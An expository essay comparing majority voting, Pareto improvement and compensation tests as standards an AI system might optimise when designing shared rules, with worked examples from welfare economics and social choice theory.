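# Majority approval, Pareto improvement and compensation tests as targets for AI-designed collective rules

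## Three tests for a shared rule, and an example on which they disagree

A collective rule applies to everyone in a group, including members who would have chosen something else. Examples include tax schedules, the formulas by which a charity shares out donated food or a hospital ranks patients waiting for a kidney, and the policy by which one chatbot answers millions of users. People have usually written such rules, but AI systems can now propose them too, or search through many candidates and recommend one. Doing either requires a standard for what makes one rule better than another.

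The three standards compared here come from voting theory and welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates policies by their effect on people's well-being. A rule has majority approval if more of the people it affects prefer it than prefer the alternative. It is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It passes the compensation test if the people who gain from it could fully compensate everyone who loses and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. Economists also call this the Kaldor-Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who each published a version of it in 1939.

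A rule that benefits everybody passes all three. Most rules hurt somebody, and on those the tests can give opposite verdicts.

### Giving an optimiser a target

An optimiser is a procedure that searches a set of options for the one with the highest score. Given a set of possible tax schedules and a scoring formula, it returns the schedule that scores highest. Anything the formula omits has no effect on the result. If the formula is average income after tax, the highest-scoring schedule might bankrupt a tenth of the town. A human committee given the same brief might refuse to approve that schedule. A language model might object too, but only because its training had supplied some further standard, and we would again have to ask who is better off under that standard.

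According to Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, once an AI system's decisions affect more than one person, aligning it becomes a problem of social choice, which is how to turn many people's conflicting preferences into one decision. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace how this problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict those comparisons, and the language model is then trained to score highly on the reward model. If people disagree only because some of them make mistakes, fitting one score to all their judgements is ordinary statistics. If they disagree about what is good, the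 same procedure sets a trade-off between their values, which becomes the developer's target even if nobody stated or chose it.

Measurement can't settle which target is right. An economist can estimate that a rule will make one person better off by 20 and four others worse off by 2 each, but whether that is a good trade is a moral question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats several ways of combining preferences, including equal weighting, consensus, priority for the worst-off and random selection, as expressions of different moral priorities. It makes the same point about the safety limits that developers place around an objective, and recommends that researchers report who defines a limit and whether it suppresses some populations more than others.

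Economists had this argument in the 1930s. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, Lionel Robbins held that choosing a social optimum is a value judgement and so lies outside economic science. Hicks found that "rather a dreadful thing to have to accept" and looked for a criterion that would hold for liberals and socialists alike. In 1947 Paul Samuelson held that it is legitimate to work out the consequences of a value judgement whether or not one shares it, a position Marc Fleurbaey quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. This position is probably the most useful for anyone designing an AI system, because one can find out whom a target favours before anybody optimises for it.

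### Counting gains and losses

The status quo, or baseline, is the starting point for measuring gains and losses. Gainers are better off under the new rule than under the status quo, and losers are worse off. The choice of baseline can change whether someone counts as a gainer or a loser. Someone who receives 5 under an old benefit scheme and 3 under its replacement loses 2 if the baseline is the old scheme, but gains 3 if the baseline is no scheme at all. The baseline need not be the present state of the world. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for example, measure each person's welfare against a hypothetical model that picks between two options at random.

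Economists use "utility" to mean a number that represents how well off a person is, but they have long disagreed about how much the number means. Ordinal utility only ranks situations. If Adam's utility is higher in situation y than in situation x, he prefers y, but we can't tell by how much. With cardinal utility, the sizes of the differences are also meaningful, so the change in Adam's utility from x to y can be twice as large as the change from y to z. Comparing Adam's change with Eve's also requires an interpersonal comparison, which means putting their utilities on a common scale.

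Nineteenth-century utilitarians assumed such a scale and added up people's utilities. Most twentieth-century economists gave this up because nobody had found a generally accepted way to measure utility, according to Allan Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the task to taking a temperature with a huge number of thermometers that work on different principles. One could average the readings, but only after choosing how much weight to give each, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set of weights to another. He considered counting everyone equally just one possible system among many.

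Some economists object to the refusal to compare people's welfare. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepts that economists can analyse Pareto optimality without comparing cardinal utilities, but argues that they cannot analyse equality and distribution that way. Amartya Sen distinguished voting from planning. He argued that a planner who ranks social alternatives may need comparable measures of welfare as well as everybody's rankings, as Christian List reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. An AI system that recommends a tax schedule is in the planner's position, so the objection applies to it.

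A ballot does not record preference intensity, which is how much a person cares about one option over another. A voter who would lose a house and a voter who would save a bus fare each have one vote.

Anyone willing to compare different people's welfare can write down a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's welfare levels into a single score. Abram Bergson introduced the general form in 1938, W = W(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ), where Uᵢ is the welfare of person i. The utilitarian version adds up the levels. Another version, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of the worst-off person, W = min(U₁, …, Uₙ). *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a paper on searching automatically for rules to govern groups of AI agents, presents both formulas and notes, as the older literature does, that choosing any specific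 formula is a value judgement. An optimiser can use either formula, but will often produce different rules depending on which one it is given.

### The tests for n people

Number the people from 1 to n, and write gᵢ for what person i gains, in money, when the new rule replaces the status quo. Gainers have a positive gᵢ, losers a negative one, and people whom the change leaves indifferent have zero. Assume for now that everyone votes for whatever brings them more money. With the status quo as the alternative, the definitions become:

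- **Majority approval:** more people have gᵢ > 0 than have gᵢ < 0. Equivalently, if each gainer's vote counts as +1, each loser's as −1 and each abstention as 0, the votes add up to more than zero.
- **Pareto improvement:** gᵢ ≥ 0 for every person, and gᵢ > 0 for at least one.
- **Compensation test:** there are transfers tᵢ between the n people, adding up to zero, such that gᵢ + tᵢ ≥ 0 for every person and gᵢ + tᵢ > 0 for at least one.

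A change therefore passes the compensation test if some set of payments would turn it into a Pareto improvement, and Feldman notes that economists also call this the potential Pareto improvement test. When everything is measured in money and transfers cost nothing, a rule passes exactly when the gainers' total gain, G, is larger than the losers' total loss, L, or equivalently when g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ > 0. The gainers can then pay the losers L, which brings every loser back to zero, and still keep G − L.

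Adding up gains and losses is safe here because there is only one good. Feldman shows that it is also safe with many goods if their relative prices don't change. If those prices do change, the compensation test can approve a move and then its reversal.

Every Pareto improvement also passes the other two tests, because it has at least one supporter, no opponents and a positive sum. (It could fail a stricter voting rule that required yes votes from more than half of all n people, for example if it helped one person in five and left the other four indifferent.) A change can pass both of the other tests without being a Pareto improvement. It can also pass either majority approval or the compensation test while failing the other, as a small example shows.

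### Five people and three candidate rules

Suppose an AI system might propose any of three rules to five households that share a street. Rule M taxes two households 5 each, pays the other three 2 each, and loses the remaining 4 to administration. Rule K lets the first household run a business that is worth 20 to it but leaves each of the other four worse off by 2 because of noise and traffic. Rule P provides for a repair that is worth 1 to each of three households and makes no difference to the other two.

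| Rule | Gains of persons 1 to 5 | Votes for and against | Sum of gains | Majority approval | Pareto improvement | Compensation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2, 2, 2, −5, −5 | 3 to 2 | −4 | passes | fails | fails |
| K | 20, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 1 to 4 | 12 | fails | fails | passes |
| P | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 to 0 | 3 | passes | passes | passes |

Rule M wins its vote but makes the street poorer overall. The three gainers gain 6 in total and the two losers lose 10, so the losers would still be down 4 even if the gainers gave them everything they gained. The vote doesn't reflect this shortfall because a loss of 5 and a gain of 2 each count as one vote.

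K, by contrast, fails the majority test but passes the compensation test. Four of the five households vote against it, although it creates by far the most value. The household that gains could fully compensate the other four at a cost of 8 and keep 12. The compensation test doesn't require it to make these payments, so the four may never receive them.

P is the only Pareto improvement of the three. It is also a small one, with a quarter of K's total.

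For the same households, an optimiser's choice among the three rules depends on its target. If the target is the sum of gains, it chooses K. If the households start out equally well off and the target is the welfare of the worst-off, it chooses P, because no household loses under P, while the worst-placed household loses 2 under K and 5 under M. Majority approval does not identify a single best rule. M and P both beat the status quo, and in pairwise votes between the rules, M beats P, P beats K and K beats M.

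A rule can pass two of the tests and still harm some people. If the three gains under M were 4 instead of 2, the rule would pass the compensation test as well as the vote, with a sum of 2, but persons 4 and 5 would still lose 5 each. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a paper on coordination among many agents, makes this objection to utilitarian objectives. It argues that the allocation with the largest total can concentrate harm on a few people, and that giving those people more weight does not by itself settle what rights they have or what anyone owes them.

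K with paid compensation is better for the street than any of the three options. If the gainer under K pays each neighbour 3, or 12 in total, the gains become (8, 1, 1, 1, 1). All five households then vote in favour, nobody loses, and the sum is still 12, so this option passes every test. A payment of 2 each would be enough for a Pareto improvement, but it would leave the neighbours indifferent. Any payment above 2 and below 5 leaves all five households better off. Where the payment should fall in that range is a question of distribution, and Hicks thought there could be no generally acceptable principle for such questions.

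The sum is 12 with or without the payment, so an optimiser that maximises total gains ranks (8, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (20, −2, −2, −2, −2) equally. If the designers want the neighbours to receive the money, they have to write that into the target. Kaldor deliberately left open whether compensation should be paid. His example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and hurt landowners. He thought whether the landowners should actually get compensation was "a political question" on which an economist as such could hardly pronounce.

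The figures so far measure welfare in money. Adding them up assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to each of the five, which is false of most real groups, and later sections drop the assumption. It matters most for K. Suppose a unit of money is worth w times as much to each of the four neighbours as to the household with the business, perhaps because they are poorer. The change in total welfare is then 20 − 8w, which is negative when w exceeds 2.5, even though the money still adds up to 12 and K still passes the compensation test. The votes do not change, and (8, 1, 1, 1, 1) is a Pareto improvement whatever the weights, because every entry is positive.

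## Pareto improvement: what it protects and why it rarely decides

The Pareto test depends only on whether each person gains or loses, not on how much. A rule fails if even one person loses, so the test rules out making anyone worse off for the sake of others. In a large group, almost every rule leaves at least one person worse off, so the test rejects nearly all of them.

### Improvement and optimality

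People often confuse Pareto improvement with Pareto optimality. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off than they were under a particular baseline and no one worse off. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

Suppose Adam and Eve have 3 loaves each, and 4 more are locked in a shed. Opening the shed gives them 10 loaves to divide. If both want as much bread as they can get, every division that hands out all 10 is Pareto optimal, including the one that gives Adam everything. There are 11 such divisions in whole loaves, but only five, from 3 for Adam and 7 for Eve to 7 for Adam and 3 for Eve, are Pareto improvements on the status quo. The other six leave one of them with less bread than before. An improvement also need not be optimal. If Adam and Eve take one loaf each from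 the shed, both gain, but two loaves go to waste.

The same gap appears on the street of five households. If they can't pay each other, rules M, K and P are all Pareto optimal, and only the status quo is not, because P is a Pareto improvement on it. M is Pareto optimal even though it makes the street poorer, because no other option gives the second household as much as 2. An AI system told to "find a Pareto-optimal rule" could therefore return M, while one told to "find a Pareto improvement" could return only P. If a developer reports that a system's rules are Pareto optimal, some people may still be worse off under them than under the status quo.

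### Consent without comparison

Economists who gave up comparing people's utilities could still use the Pareto test, because multiplying one person's utility by a thousand doesn't change whether that person gains or loses. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), that if "better off" means whatever a person would choose, an economist can be sure that a change raises total welfare only if everybody agrees to it. (People whom the change leaves indifferent have no reason to object.) They concede that this still rests on an ethical premise, though a weak one that most people should accept.

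The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell built a theory of taxation on unanimous consent in 1896. Thomas (2023) explains in *Knut Wicksell* that Wicksell wanted taxes to be like ordinary purchases, where nobody pays more for a thing than they think it is worth. His parliament would vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it. If the benefits exceed the costs, some division of the costs leaves everyone better off, and all parties can vote for it. If no division wins everyone over, Wicksell took this as proof that the project was not worth its cost.

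A unanimous vote on a rule and its payments together can show whether the rule creates or destroys value, without anyone having to measure utility. Rule K wins everyone's vote once it comes with payments to the neighbours. No set of payments could do the same for rule M, because its losers lose more than its gainers gain. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the houses around it. If the smoke does more damage than it would cost to stop, some tax on the householders and subsidy to the factory will win the consent of both sides.

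Wicksell thought that unanimity would enlarge the state, because people would stop resisting useful projects once they knew nobody could overcharge them. He also saw that reaching full unanimity might take too much effort. According to *Wicksell, Knut*, an entry on Libertarianism.org, he relaxed the requirement to three quarters or seven eighths of the votes.

Buchanan and Tullock turned that compromise into a theory, which they set out in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of the same book. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a group of N people before knowing which side of future votes he will be on. If k people must agree before the group acts, he expects two kinds of cost:

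- **External costs, C(k):** what he loses when others take decisions against his interests. These fall as k rises and reach zero at k = N, where he can block anything that hurts him.
- **Decision costs, D(k):** the time and effort that reaching agreement takes. These rise with k, and rise steeply as k approaches N.

He picks the k that makes C(k) + D(k) smallest. If reaching agreement took no time or effort, he would always pick unanimity. Because it does, he will accept a smaller k for routine public services and insist on a k close to N where a decision could take away his property.

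Suppose the households on the street expect a long series of rules like M, and each expects to be among the three gainers 60% of the time. With gains of 2 and losses of 5, each household averages 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8 per decision, so all five would want a veto. If the gains are 4, the average is +0.4, and all five do better over time under majority rule, even though each decision leaves two of them worse off. All five could therefore agree to adopt it. This depends on the households taking turns losing, however. If the same two lose every vote, they lose 5 each time and have no reason to agree.

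### Most changes hurt somebody

Suppose a new rule gives each of n people an independent 1% chance of losing. The chance that nobody loses is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 people and about 0.004% for 1,000. Unanimous agreement is even harder to get when comparing two new rules with each other. If each of ten people is equally likely to prefer either rule, independently of the others, the chance that all ten agree is 1 in 512.

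In practice, people's losses are correlated. A rule that could only hurt dentists either hurts many of them or hurts nobody, so the chance that nobody loses is higher than the formula gives. But a national tax schedule or a chatbot's policy affects people in so many different situations that the correlation raises this chance only a little. The Pareto criterion can't rank two rules that each help some people and hurt others, and an economist who relies on it alone is, in Buchanan and Tullock's words, "simply silent on such matters".

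One reply is to apply the test earlier, before anyone knows who will lose. If a rule gives everybody a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 10, each person gains 0.89 on average. Judged by these averages, the rule is a Pareto improvement, although about ten people in a group of 1,000 will lose 10 each. Applying the test this way makes it much more useful, but it then protects people's prospects rather than their actual outcomes. This approach works only if the risk is spread across everybody.

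### Why a consistent optimiser has to accept some losses

Unlike an economist, who can decline to rank two rules, an optimiser that must pick one needs a ranking. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that sharply limits the form such a ranking can take.

Suppose each person ranks options by expected utility, which means valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a planner does the same. Suppose also that the planner is indifferent whenever everyone is, and prefers any change that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. Harsanyi's theorem says that the planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

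W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with every weight wᵢ above zero.

In the proof, the planner is indifferent whenever everyone is, so the planner's score can depend only on the list of people's utilities. Each person values an even chance of two outcomes at the average of their two values, and so does the planner. The score must therefore be linear in those utilities, which makes it a weighted sum plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The weights are positive because the planner favors any change that benefits someone and harms nobody.

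With positive weights, a large enough gain to one person outweighs a small enough loss to another. A planner who respects Pareto therefore can't also refuse every change that has a loser, unless people's preferences never conflict. For example, suppose option A gives Adam +3 and Eve −1, and option B gives Adam −1 and Eve +3. A fair coin toss between A and B is worth +1 on average to each person, so both prefer it to the status quo, and the planner must too. The planner values the toss at the average of A and B, so at least one of those options must also beat the status quo, though each has a loser. A system that insisted on no losers would accept the toss and then reject the result, whichever way the coin fell.

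The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Two planners can both satisfy its conditions and disagree about nearly every trade-off, so choosing the weights requires the comparison between people that the Pareto test avoided. One can also reject the conditions. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that when two patients need one kidney, a planner may reasonably prefer tossing a coin to giving it to the first, because the toss treats both fairly. A planner who values only expected utility is indifferent between these options if the two patients count equally. Diamond's objection is a good reason to doubt that fair planners must maximise expected utility, but it doesn't provide a rule without losers, since one patient still goes without the kidney.

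### Which status quo?

Abolishing slavery makes slaveholders worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement on a society with slaves unless somebody compensates them. The test would protect any other starting distribution too, however people came by what they have. Buchanan and Tullock's smoking factory is a milder example. The householders pay the factory to stop only because the status quo lets it smoke. If they began with a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them to keep smoking.

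Wicksell replied that the starting point should be corrected. He wrote that there can be justice only among equals, and according to Thomas he proposed confiscatory inheritance taxes to level people's opportunities, so that unanimous bargains would start from a fairer distribution. This is a reasonable answer, but heirs to large fortunes would veto such a tax under his own voting rule. The correction therefore requires a standard other than the Pareto test for what people should start with. Wicksell also listed obstruction by a minority with a veto among the sources of political injustice.

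Rae (1975) rejects the ideal of consent. He argues that people can't escape being vulnerable to the authority of others, and that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. The simplest case that supports his view is a dispute in which one person wants a change and the other doesn't. If they need unanimity to act, the second gets his way, even though the first never consented to the status quo. An AI system that recommends rules on the principle "do nothing unless nobody loses" likewise favours whoever does well at present.

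### Vetoes and private information

A veto lets its holder demand more than compensation for the harm. Each of the four neighbours needs only 2 to accept the business, but if three of them settle for 2, the fourth can ask for almost 14 before the business stops being worthwhile. If all four ask for 6, the total is 24, the business never opens, and the street misses out on a gain of 12. Economists call this the hold-out problem. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock say that under unanimity each voter has a monopoly on something essential, his own consent, and that the most stubborn will get the most. They think bargaining costs might approach infinity in large groups.

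Their remedy is to require slightly less than unanimous agreement. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, also from their book, describes towns where a zoning change goes ahead unless 20% of nearby owners protest. An owner who holds out for the whole surplus can no longer block the change alone, and will probably take a modest payment instead. The same chapter argues that in diverse communities, agreement is harder to reach and people have more to fear from decisions they can't block. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that such communities should decide fewer things collectively. An AI developer with millions of very different users could follow this advice by letting each user choose some settings instead of looking for one rule for all.

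Buchanan and Tullock thought that rational people would reach an efficient bargain eventually, so that the main cost of unanimity was wasted effort. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this is too optimistic when people know their own gains and losses and others don't. Take a seller who values an object at c and a buyer who values it at v. Each knows only their own figure, the two figures are independent, and the ranges they might come from overlap. The theorem says that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

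- The object changes hands whenever v is greater than c, and never when it is lower.
- Neither side can do better by misreporting its value.
- Both sides expect to be at least as well off as if they had stayed away.
- Nobody outside the deal puts in money.

A buyer has a reason to understate their value if their own report affects the price they pay, so to keep the buyer honest, the price has to depend on the seller's report, c. To keep the seller honest, the amount the seller receives has to depend on the buyer's report, v. The buyer then pays c and the seller receives v, so someone else has to cover the difference, v − c. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no cleverer scheme eliminates this shortfall.

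If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure without outside money allows a trade only when v exceeds c by at least ¼. It misses about 44% of the trades that would benefit both sides, but these are the less valuable ones, so it still captures about 84% of the possible gain. Larger groups do worse. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone has a veto over a shared project whose cost grows with the group, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the project is worth its cost.

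The neighbours are in the same position as the seller, except that they are selling their consent. If an AI system asks them what they would lose and promises that nobody will end up worse off, each has a reason to exaggerate. The system could instead estimate their losses from other evidence, such as noise measurements or house prices, and pay them accordingly. They would then have much less reason to lie, but a neighbour whose loss the system underestimated could no longer use a veto to correct the mistake.

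### Preferences about other people's lives

So far each household has cared only about its own position. People also have preferences about how others live, and Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that these can bring even unanimous agreement into conflict with personal freedom. He starts from the idea that some choices belong to the individual. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. Sen requires only that at least two people each have one pair of options where their own preference decides society's choice.

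Sen's best-known example concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to have to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
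|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |

The choice between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads" is Prude's own business, and he prefers not to read, so "nobody reads" must rank above "Prude reads". The choice between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" is Lewd's, and he prefers to read, so "Lewd reads" must rank above "nobody reads". Together these rankings put "Lewd reads" above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", and the Pareto principle requires society to agree with them. The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever option society picks, another ranks above it.

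In a later reply to two critics, Sen noted that they did not dispute his proof, only his definition of liberalism. Some philosophers would apply the Pareto principle to the choice of a code of rights and then let people use their rights as they like, in which case Lewd reads the book and Prude tolerates it. Others point out that the two men could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Both would gain by their own standards, but someone would have to check that Prude actually read it. A third option is to ignore preferences about what other people read, which restores the freedom but gives up the idea that a Pareto improvement is whatever everyone agrees to by their own standards.

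Such preferences create vetoes under the improvement test. The repair under P leaves the fifth household as it was. If that household resents its neighbours' gains, its change becomes negative and P fails the test.

### Could a powerful AI be a Pareto improvement?

Writers on AI alignment have debated an extreme case of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In one version, delegates representing each person negotiate over what the AI should do, and if they can't agree, one of them is drawn at random to decide. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this rewards malice, because the more harm a delegate would do if drawn, the more the others will concede to prevent it.

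An obvious fix is to let the delegates consider only Pareto improvements on a world without such an AI. The post argues that there aren't any, and the discussion beneath it gives the example of two people, Bob and Dave. Bob regards Dave as a heretic and thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. He would consider an AI that spares Dave unethical, and he would rather have no such AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, however much he personally gained from it. Dave doesn't want to be punished, so he is worse off than he would be without the AI if it punishes him, and Bob is worse off if it doesn't.

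Some commenters thought that bargaining could make the patch work. One imagined dividing twenty cakes among nine heretics and one fanatic, who counts each cake for himself as +1 and each cake for a heretic as −1. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, he comes out 2 ahead and every heretic gains 1. The division is hardly fair, but everyone is better off. This works whenever a spiteful person can be compensated for other people's gains, as most people probably can, but Bob by assumption cannot.

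The other main reply was that Bob's view would not survive extrapolation. A better-informed Bob might find that the concept of heresy makes no sense, or notice that he already tolerates unpunished heretics. The answer was that Bob holds a value and is not mistaken about any fact, so an extrapolation that removed the value would change who he is. The objection also holds even if only one such person exists. If one person in a billion kept Bob's view after reflection, a population of eight billion would contain about eight of them, and the chance of there being none would be about 0.03%.

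Changing the baseline did not solve the problem either. One commenter suggested counting losses from the point where the AI already exists but does nothing, so that Bob could no longer object to its existence. But someone slightly different from Bob might not mind an idle AI and still object as soon as it acted without punishing Dave. The commenter who had defended the patch eventually agreed that such preferences make it very unlikely that any Pareto improvement exists. They cited survey results in which over 16% of people said they would like to make some others suffer even if it meant going to hell with them.

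This doesn't prove that the set is empty, because that depends on what real people would want after a kind of reflection that nobody can yet carry out. But a few uncompromising people would be enough to empty it, so a strict Pareto test looks unusable for a decision that affects everyone. In practice, economists avoid the problem by leaving out people like Bob. For example, they call a tax reform a Pareto improvement without asking whether it upsets anyone who wants heretics to suffer.

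*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, an earlier discussion on the Alignment Forum, suggests making that exclusion explicit. The AI would count a preference about a person, say Steve, only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI counting it. This rule would discard a plain wish for Dave to suffer. Bob's complaint is harder to classify, because he can present it as a view about who should govern the world rather than about Dave. If the rule discards that too, the AI may pass the test, but Bob will still consider himself worse off.

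## Compensation tests: how they work and where they contradict themselves

Applied strictly, the Pareto test leaves an adviser with almost nothing to recommend, and British economists argued about this problem in the 1930s. Robbins had ruled comparisons of different people's welfare out of economic science. Economists had long supported repealing the Corn Laws, and in 1938 Roy Harrod asked what became of the case for repeal if such comparisons were excluded. Repeal cost landowners money, so anyone who called it a gain for the country was weighing their losses against other people's gains. Harrod wrote that without such comparisons the economist as an adviser was "completely stultified". According to HET Website, Robbins answered in 1981 that he would defend repeal on the grounds that it brought wider markets and greater freedom of choice, because any comparison of utilities would be highly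 conjectural.

### Compensation and bribes

In a short 1939 note replying to Harrod and Robbins, Kaldor argued that the case for repeal had never needed the comparison. If free trade in grain raised the country's total income, the government could tax those who gained, restore the landowners' incomes, and still leave somebody better off. The encyclopedia.com article *Welfare Economics* dates the "New Welfare Economics" from this note, though it calls the date somewhat arbitrary.

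Repeal of the Corn Laws may not have raised total income. *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel* (Irwin and Chepeliev, 2020) models the British economy of 1841 and finds that repeal left overall welfare roughly unchanged, because worse terms of trade offset the gains in efficiency. On that estimate, Kaldor's own example barely passes his test, if it passes at all.

Hicks took up the idea in the same year. Hicks first defined a "permitted reorganisation" as one that makes nobody worse off. He then observed that under private enterprise no simple reform qualifies, because reforms change prices and every price change hurts either the buyers or the sellers. So he widened the definition to include any reorganisation that could pay for compensation and still show a net advantage. In 1940 he added a second test, which runs in the opposite direction. If S is the status quo and N the new state,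 the two tests are:

- **Kaldor's test:** the move from S to N passes if some redistribution of what people have in N would leave somebody better off than in S and nobody worse off.
- **Hicks's test:** the move passes if no redistribution of what people have in S would leave somebody better off than in N and nobody worse off.

A change passes Hicks's test if the losers could not bribe the gainers to give it up. Rule K, the business on the street of five households, passes both this test and Kaldor's. The neighbours could offer at most 8 to keep the business closed, and the owner, who gains 20, would refuse. When money is the only good, the two tests agree except in ties.

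Both tests assume that moving money between people costs nothing. *An Efficiency Approach to the Evaluation of Policy Changes* (Coate, 1999) explains that later economists often count only the compensation that real taxes and benefits could deliver. The owner has 20 to give and the neighbours need 8, so K passes this stricter version only if at least 40% of what the government collects reaches them. Hicks had similarly wanted economists to subtract any output lost through the compensation scheme itself, and he expected that many reforms with small gains would then fail.

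### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's test. This can happen with just two people and two goods. Suppose Adam and Eve each get utility from the number of apples, x, and pears, y, that they have. Adam's utility is u₁ = x + 2y, so a pear is worth two apples to him. Eve's is u₂ = 2x + y, so an apple is worth two pears to her. In state A, Adam has two apples and Eve has one pear. In state B, Adam has one apple and Eve has two pears.

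| | Adam has | Eve has | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 apples | 1 pear | 2 | 1 |
| State B | 1 apple | 2 pears | 1 | 2 |
| B's fruit, redistributed | 1 apple, 1 pear | 1 pear | 3 | 1 |
| A's fruit, redistributed | 1 apple | 1 apple, 1 pear | 1 | 3 |

Moving from A to B hurts Adam and helps Eve. But if Eve then gave Adam one of her two pears, he would have 3 instead of the 2 he had in A, and she would still have the 1 she had in A, so the move passes the test. Moving back from B to A hurts Eve, but Adam could then give her one of his two apples, which would bring her to 3 and leave him with the 1 he had in B, so the move back also passes.

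*Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) credits these holdings to the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, who used them in 1980 to argue that the compensation test is useless for making decisions.

An optimiser that keeps a current rule and replaces it with any challenger that passes Kaldor's test would switch from A to B and back forever. A time limit would end the loop, but the recommendation would then depend on when the time ran out. Under Hicks's test both switches fail, so the same optimiser would always recommend the rule it started with.

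### Crossing frontiers

The usual explanation uses the utility-possibility frontier, which gives the highest utility Eve can reach at each level of Adam's utility with the goods available. If fruit can be cut into pieces, the frontiers for the two states are as follows.

| Adam's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve's highest utility with A's fruit | 5 | 4½ | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Eve's highest utility with B's fruit | 4 | 3½ | 3 | 2½ | 2 |

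A's fruit is better for the pair when Eve gets the larger share, because it contains more apples, while B's is better when Adam does. The frontiers cross where both have a utility of 8/3. A move passes Kaldor's test when the starting point lies inside the new state's frontier. When two frontiers cross, each state's starting point can lie inside the other state's frontier.

Letting Adam and Eve trade doesn't necessarily help. In both states each of them holds some of the fruit they like less. If they swap one apple for one pear, utilities in A rise to (3, 2) and those in B to (2, 3), and neither state then leaves any mutually beneficial trade undone. The reversal remains. B's fruit could give Adam 3 and Eve 2½, which beats (3, 2), and A's fruit could give Adam 2 and Eve 4, which beats (2, 3). (When people do leave trades undone, a reversal doesn't even require crossing frontiers. Two wasteful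 divisions of the same basket can each pass against the other.)

### Scitovsky's double test and Gorman's objection

Scitovsky proposed that a change should have to pass both Kaldor's test and Hicks's. A change passes Hicks's test exactly when its reversal fails Kaldor's, so the double test requires that the change pass Kaldor's test and its reversal fail it. A change and its reversal can therefore never both pass the double test, but many pairs of states, including A and B, go unranked.

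The double test is also not transitive. Gorman (1955) proved in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics* that one state can beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third. HET Website illustrates this with a diagram of three economies, D, F and G, that have different production possibilities. G beats D and D beats F, but the frontiers for F and G cross so that each passes Kaldor's test against the other, and the double test therefore ranks neither above the other.

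With a fourth state, the double test can produce a cycle, ranking each state above the one before it and the first above the last. This can happen even when the states are just different divisions of a few pieces of fruit between Adam and Eve, with the same tastes as before.

| State | Adam has | Eve has | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pears | 4 apples | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 1 apple | 8 | 2 |
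| 3 | 4 pears | 2 apples | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 pear | 2 apples, 4 pears | 2 | 8 |

Each state beats the one before it, and state 1 beats state 4:

- **From 1 to 2:** there is one more apple than before, so Adam could give Eve enough to restore her old utility and keep a gain. State 1's fruit could not match state 2, because Adam would need all of it to reach 8.
- **From 2 to 3:** Eve gains and Adam loses nothing. State 2's fruit could not do as well, because giving Adam his 8 leaves at most one apple for Eve.
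- **From 3 to 4:** there is one more pear, so Eve could compensate Adam. State 3's fruit could not match state 4, because Eve would need all of it to reach 8.
- **From 4 to 1:** Adam gains and Eve loses nothing. State 4's fruit could not do as well, because giving Eve her 8 leaves at most one pear for Adam.

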